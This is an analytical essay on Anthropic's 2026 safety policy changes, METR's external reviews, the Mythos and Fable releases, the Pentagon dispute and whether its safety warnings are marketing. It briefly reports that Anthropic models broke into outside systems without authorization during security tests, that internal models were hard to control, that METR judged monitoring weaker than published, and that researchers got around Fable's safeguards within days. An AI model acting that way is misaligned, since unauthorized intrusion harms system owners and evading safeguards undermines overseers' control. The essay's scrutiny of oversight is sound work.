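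In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons in one respect and broadened it in another. The February version covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts, while the May version covers only models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. But the May version also includes weapons about as bad as COVID-19, where the February version was concerned with far worse ones. Anthropic said the change better matched the threat it was concerned about. Nothing in the text contradicts that, though it was the company's second change to a threshold in two months.

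### What the new policy added

The rewrite requires Anthropic to publish much more than before, which critics sometimes overlook. In its risk reports, the company must cover all its public models and the riskiest internal ones, and state whether the benefits justify the dangers. It must acknowledge a serious absolute risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, the chief executive needs the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report. Since April the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and reject reviewers Anthropic proposes.

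These are real restrictions, and they fit the learning explanation well. Competition can't explain them, because none of them helps to sell Claude. In 2023 Anthropic told the public what it would do, but under these restrictions it mostly promises to explain what it has done.

The policy also requires a "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". The company met two of them by April 2026. On 5 May, according to Anthropic's log of changes, it moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted to put the people and money into a broader security effort first. It also removed its goal on data retention, saying that a deadline wouldn't help. Moving a deadline ten days before it falls due doesn't inspire confidence, but under the old policy outsiders probably wouldn't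 have known about the deadline.

The reports are more useful if competent outsiders can check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and helped devise the original policy, has done most of the checking. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

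METR's later findings were less favorable to Anthropic. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

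METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both Anthropic and METR were judging uncertain evidence. Still, if Anthropic leans towards thinking that it hasn't reached its thresholds, the rules that depend on them will take effect late.

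Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR did have the right to disclose that the cuts existed and that they mattered, which is much better than having to keep quiet about them.

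### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies backed the industry-wide approach in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it called for the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within hours. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 Anthropic employees and 330 OpenAI employees.

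Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused some training after its models had got into outside systems during security tests. It moved teams to other work, and they had to meet security criteria before going back. Nothing in the July policy clearly required this, since Anthropic had no obvious lead and its rivals had similar problems. The pause is the best evidence that Anthropic meant it when it said it "would strongly consider pausing". But the pause was partial and came after the incidents, and OpenAI was also pausing some training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would stop while its main rival carried on.

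The company used the occasion to call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Gizmodo replied that such calls let AI companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic had just paused some of its own training, but Gizmodo is right that asking for a rule is much easier than following one alone.

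As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic took the same position with investors, except that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own. He thinks the filing also plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic told employees and the public that slowing down might be necessary, but emphasized more reassuring points to investors. That resembles the contrast between *Core views* and the 2023 investor deck.

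In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and report incidents. This goes further than anything in the earlier policies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 15 October a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators.

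The company has been less open with others. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, on the same day it promised METR wide-ranging access. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the refusal was at most temporary. But the episode shows that, without a legal duty, Anthropic still decides who examines which model.

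Some of the people best placed to judge are unhappy. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a public letter in February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people in the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't say which pressures he meant or name a decision they had changed. The researcher who left before the listing in September was blunter about the danger and accused the frontier companies as a group. Neither letter documents a case in which Anthropic put sales ahead of a safety finding.

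On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic had already told investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that fears of catastrophic or existential risk existed even "within our organization".

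Axios reported the views of insiders, and outsiders can't tell how many of the staff share them. The report matters mainly in light of METR's finding a month earlier that the July models were safe enough, largely because they weren't very capable. If Anthropic now has much more capable models, that reason is weaker, and the company must rely more on the safeguards that METR found inadequate.

Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required a pause if a model outgrew its safeguards. Today the company would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if its closest rivals could all show that their own models were safe, and the Axios report suggests that OpenAI has much the same problem. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The current policy sets one deadline, which gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis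 after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public.

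## Does commercial success show that the warnings are marketing?

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause doesn't show that it made up the dangers, since a company can fear a technology and still decide that stopping while others continue won't help. But some critics think the warnings are a way of selling Claude, and they point to the company's growth as evidence.

### The case for marketing

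A warning about a product is also a claim about what the product can do. If a company says its software might one day end the human race, business customers may conclude that it is capable enough for routine work such as processing invoices, and investors may conclude that it deserves enormous sums of money. The warnings also make the company look responsible, which should appeal to banks, hospitals and other buyers who are nervous about AI. Anthropic has warned more insistently than most of its competitors, and its revenue grew about 800-fold in under three years. On this view, people should not take Anthropic's warnings at face value, because it has earned so much by voicing them.

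Richard Seymour made a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* on 16 September 2026. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. His examples are statements by Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned with a warning that September, and Evan Hubinger, the colleague who put the odds of extinction above 10%. Seymour thinks insiders who make such statements are mainly telling the public that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment, while drawing attention away from the damage AI already does. He accuses no one of lying and has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

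The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that in October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to scare the government into writing rules that suited it. Expensive safety rules can protect a large company because small competitors struggle to afford them.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes safety and regulation as part of Anthropic's brand identity, and notes that the company supports only the rules it prefers. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, then softened its opposition after legislators amended it, without quite endorsing it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and Anthropic later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Lansing's criticism is fair, but it undermines Sacks's accusation, because a company trying to crush small rivals with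 regulation should have preferred the heavier bill. Both bills were also aimed mainly at the largest developers, so neither would have done much to keep newcomers out.

### Who rejects it

The blogger Scott Alexander calls all these stories "clearly false". His first argument, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn the public about AI, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried.

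Alexander's second answer is that Dario Amodei was giving the same warnings long before he had a company. In October 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei joined a long debate about how to make superintelligent AI safe. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Anthropic's recent calls for a coordinated slowdown closely resemble that proposal.

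The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, since hardly anyone would fake a worry for eight years in preparation for founding a company. The survey is less relevant to the accusation, because it shows only that AI companies didn't invent the fear. A company can still exploit a fear that independent experts share, as insurers do when they advertise with pictures of house fires. Alexander is also mostly refuting the idea of a deliberate plot, but Seymour's claim doesn't require one, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement.

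### Why growth decides so little

Suppose there are 100 AI companies whose leaders believe their warnings and 100 whose leaders don't. Thirty of the sincere companies grow as fast as Anthropic has. Thirty-six of the insincere ones do, because they are a little freer to say whatever sells. For someone who knows nothing else about a company, learning that it grew this fast should raise the chance that it is insincere from 50% to 36 in 66, or about 55%.

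Growth would be much stronger evidence of insincerity if insincere companies were far more likely to achieve it. If 90 of them grew this fast, compared with 30 of the sincere ones, the chance that a company growing this fast was insincere would be 75%. But the marketing argument contains no reason to expect such a gap, because a frightening warning impresses customers just as much when it is sincere. Even proof that the warnings had brought in billions of dollars in Claude sales would therefore reveal very little about whether Anthropic believes them.

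If 20 of the 30 sincere companies would give up a valuable contract over a principle, but only 6 of the 36 insincere ones would, then seeing a company do so lowers the chance that it is insincere from 55% to about 23% (6 in 26). All the figures in this example are hypothetical, since nobody can measure the real ones, but the chance of insincerity falls whenever sincere companies are more likely than insincere ones to make the sacrifice.

 

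The useful evidence comes from cases where caution and revenue pull in different directions.

Claude's skill at programming also explains most of Anthropic's growth without reference to the warnings. Dates prove little by themselves. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion and had dropped it by $380 billion. The article sensibly doesn't claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's valuation rose at every stage, so anything it did in 2026 happened at a higher valuation than anything it did in 2023.

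### What Anthropic told investors

The S-1 is a good test of the marketing theory. If warnings about danger help sell AI by making it seem powerful, we would expect Anthropic to have stressed the danger to the investors it was asking for more than $80 billion.

Anthropic presents safety as an asset. On the cover of the filing, it describes its unusual corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also treats its good name as a source of business. Nolan reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors and warns of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon. Buyers seem to care about trust, though it may be trust of a fairly ordinary kind. A bank can want a supplier that protects its data and stays out of trouble with the government without having any view about human extinction.

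Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could cost them money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and in September Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic says it has backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expects to continue.

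If Anthropic's warnings were a scheme for regulatory capture, the scheme has gone badly, at least in Washington. The official who accused the company of it was advising the president on AI policy at the time. Anthropic could still benefit from state laws or a friendlier administration, so the theory could still be right, but a company guided only by profit would probably have toned down its warnings by now.

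Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its filing for investors and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Nolan, by contrast, thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to list. Both descriptions are reasonable. Few companies tell shareholders that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the wording is mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic apparently judged that dwelling on the danger wouldn't help sell its shares. This counts against the theory that it uses fear to sell, although it also shows that the company adjusts its emphasis to suit the buyer.

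### Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave access to more than forty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers did. It had no plan at that point for a general release.

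Seven weeks later, Anthropic expected to offer models of the same class to every customer. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic says differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. When a request to Fable touches on hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or copying the model, the less capable Claude Opus answers instead.

By holding Mythos back, Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales of its best model. Outsiders can't estimate how much revenue it lost, because customers could still buy Opus and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. The delay also gave a competitor, the French company Mistral, an opportunity to start developing a model for European banks that had no access to Mythos. Fable's safeguards are a continuing commercial disadvantage, because a security team that pays for the best model sometimes gets a weaker one.

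But the announcement was also very good advertising for a company that sells to businesses. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called financial executives together to warn them about Mythos. Several of the largest American banks then began testing it at the officials' urging. A sceptic can add that Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone. Industry estimates in the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and very large models are expensive to run.

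Tech Trenches sees a precedent in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI considered the full version too dangerous to release, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. GPT-2 looks harmless now. Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time and may have learned how well a frightening announcement works. He may just as well have always been nervous about releases. Alexander describes him at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia", constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to publish.

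Anthropic probably did oversell some of what Mythos could do. In one of its tests, the model took full control of an imitation of the Firefox browser 72.4% of the time, but the rate fell below 5% without the two easiest bugs. Outside testers also found that eight freely available models could all spot one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But the danger was real. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched 271 vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos, and Britain's AI Security Institute ranked the model first in its simulated cyberattacks.

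The June release of Fable is harder to explain than the April announcement. Anthropic had held Mythos back to give defenders a head start, and by May the first fifty partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The security researcher Patrick Garrity reported that by September they had disclosed only 10% of the flaws and developers had fixed fewer than 1%. Anthropic therefore released Fable when repairs had barely begun. It relied on the new safeguards to keep hackers from using the model, but Amazon's researchers got around them within days.

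Still, an insincere company could have got the publicity and then released the model after two weeks. If sincere companies are twice as likely as insincere ones to behave as Anthropic did, which seems about right, the 55% in the earlier example falls to about 38%. Anthropic's behavior is therefore useful evidence of sincerity, but far from conclusive.

### The price of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the military use Claude for "any lawful use" has a clearer price. It put at risk a contract worth $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The supply-chain designation that followed threatened much more. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the estimates that the company's executives gave a federal court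 in March:

| Business affected | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million of annual recurring revenue lost immediately |
| All public-sector customers | More than $500 million of expected recurring revenue could shrink or disappear |
| A partner that chose a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million of anticipated revenue lost |
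| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million of deals disrupted |
| The whole company | 2026 revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" |

More than 100 business customers also asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. Axios reported later in March that insiders expected a lasting blacklisting to cost tens of billions of dollars over the coming years.

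Anthropic was asking the court to stop the designation, so its executives had good reason to emphasise the harm. The commercial deals they described individually come to only about $300 million, less than 1% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. But the loss the managers expected when they refused is better evidence of their sincerity than what the refusal eventually cost. A loss of even $2 billion would have been more than a tenth of the $19 billion run rate Anthropic had announced that month. The company could have tried to end the dispute at any time by accepting the Pentagon's wording. It went to court instead, and in September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

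OpenAI's behaviour shows that the profitable alternative was available. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. OpenAI later admitted that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions.

That admission also supports a more cynical reading, that Anthropic avoided a deal that would have embarrassed it. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits, and a company competing for a small number of researchers gains a lot from such admiration. The limits were also narrow, and Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost for as long as it needed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the clash was as much about politics as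 about military uses of AI.

The goodwill was probably worth something, but managers who expected to lose billions of dollars are unlikely to have thought it would cover the loss. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but it is less direct evidence that the warnings are sincere, because someone could oppose mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds and still think talk of extinction is absurd. The company's 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers, which also cost it revenue, has a similar limitation.

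### The public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its S-1, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the pledge needs stockholders' approval and that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities, or give money directly to groups such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

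Anthropic has committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the offer price on a fully diluted basis. By the company's count, that stake, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth and the programme that matches employees' donations together dedicate roughly 20% of Anthropic to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Few companies have promised anything close to that share.

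But Anthropic hasn't given the shares away yet. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. Moving shares into a subsidiary costs the other shareholders nothing until the subsidiary sells them or gives them away. The real test will be how quickly the fund gives out the money. A separate charity, with its own trustees and a legal duty to spend the money on its purposes, would have been a firmer commitment.

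The timing is another reason for suspicion. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the pledge in the context of a record-breaking share sale and an increasingly hostile public. A company in that position would obviously benefit from good news. But if Anthropic does spend the money, $75 billion would be a very expensive way to get it.

Even if the fund is generous, it is weak evidence about the warnings, because it doesn't make Anthropic choose between safety and revenue. Suppose the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the company's value rises to $2.25 trillion. The fund could then hold 7%, worth about $158 billion, so it would have gained $83 billion from the company's growth. This benefits the recipients, as Anthropic says, but it also gives employees a charitable reason to want faster growth. An employee who thinks a model needs three more months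 of testing has to consider what the delay might cost displaced workers as well as shareholders.

### Sincere warnings and bad incentives

Amodei and many of his staff very probably believe what they say about the dangers of AI, but that doesn't make them right or the company's decisions good. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company doesn't see them as justifications. According to the essay, Anthropic really believes that it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and this belief "excuses decision after decision".

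A sincere company may be more vulnerable to this than a cynical one, because a cynic who releases a model too early knows why he did it. Someone who believes the world is safer with Anthropic leading the field can treat almost any step that helps the business as a step towards safety, and may never notice which reason decided the matter. The Fable release could be an example. Anthropic may honestly have concluded in June that its safeguards were good enough, but it reached that conclusion while every week of delay was costing it sales.

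Whether the warnings are true is a separate question. Seymour thinks they rest on a confusion, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He argues that researchers start by using goals as a convenient way to describe a model's behaviour, then come to treat them as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He is right that this step needs evidence. But a system can do damage whether or not it really wants anything. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests while pursuing the tasks they had been given.

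Anthropic's incentives may show most clearly in the remedies it recommends. It has mostly favoured transparency laws, limits on chips for China and a slowdown that applies to everyone, all of which would leave it in business and some of which would hurt its competitors. A general slowdown would hurt Anthropic too, because it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, so its support for one is more credible than its support for export controls. But it will lose nothing by supporting a slowdown unless governments agree to impose one.
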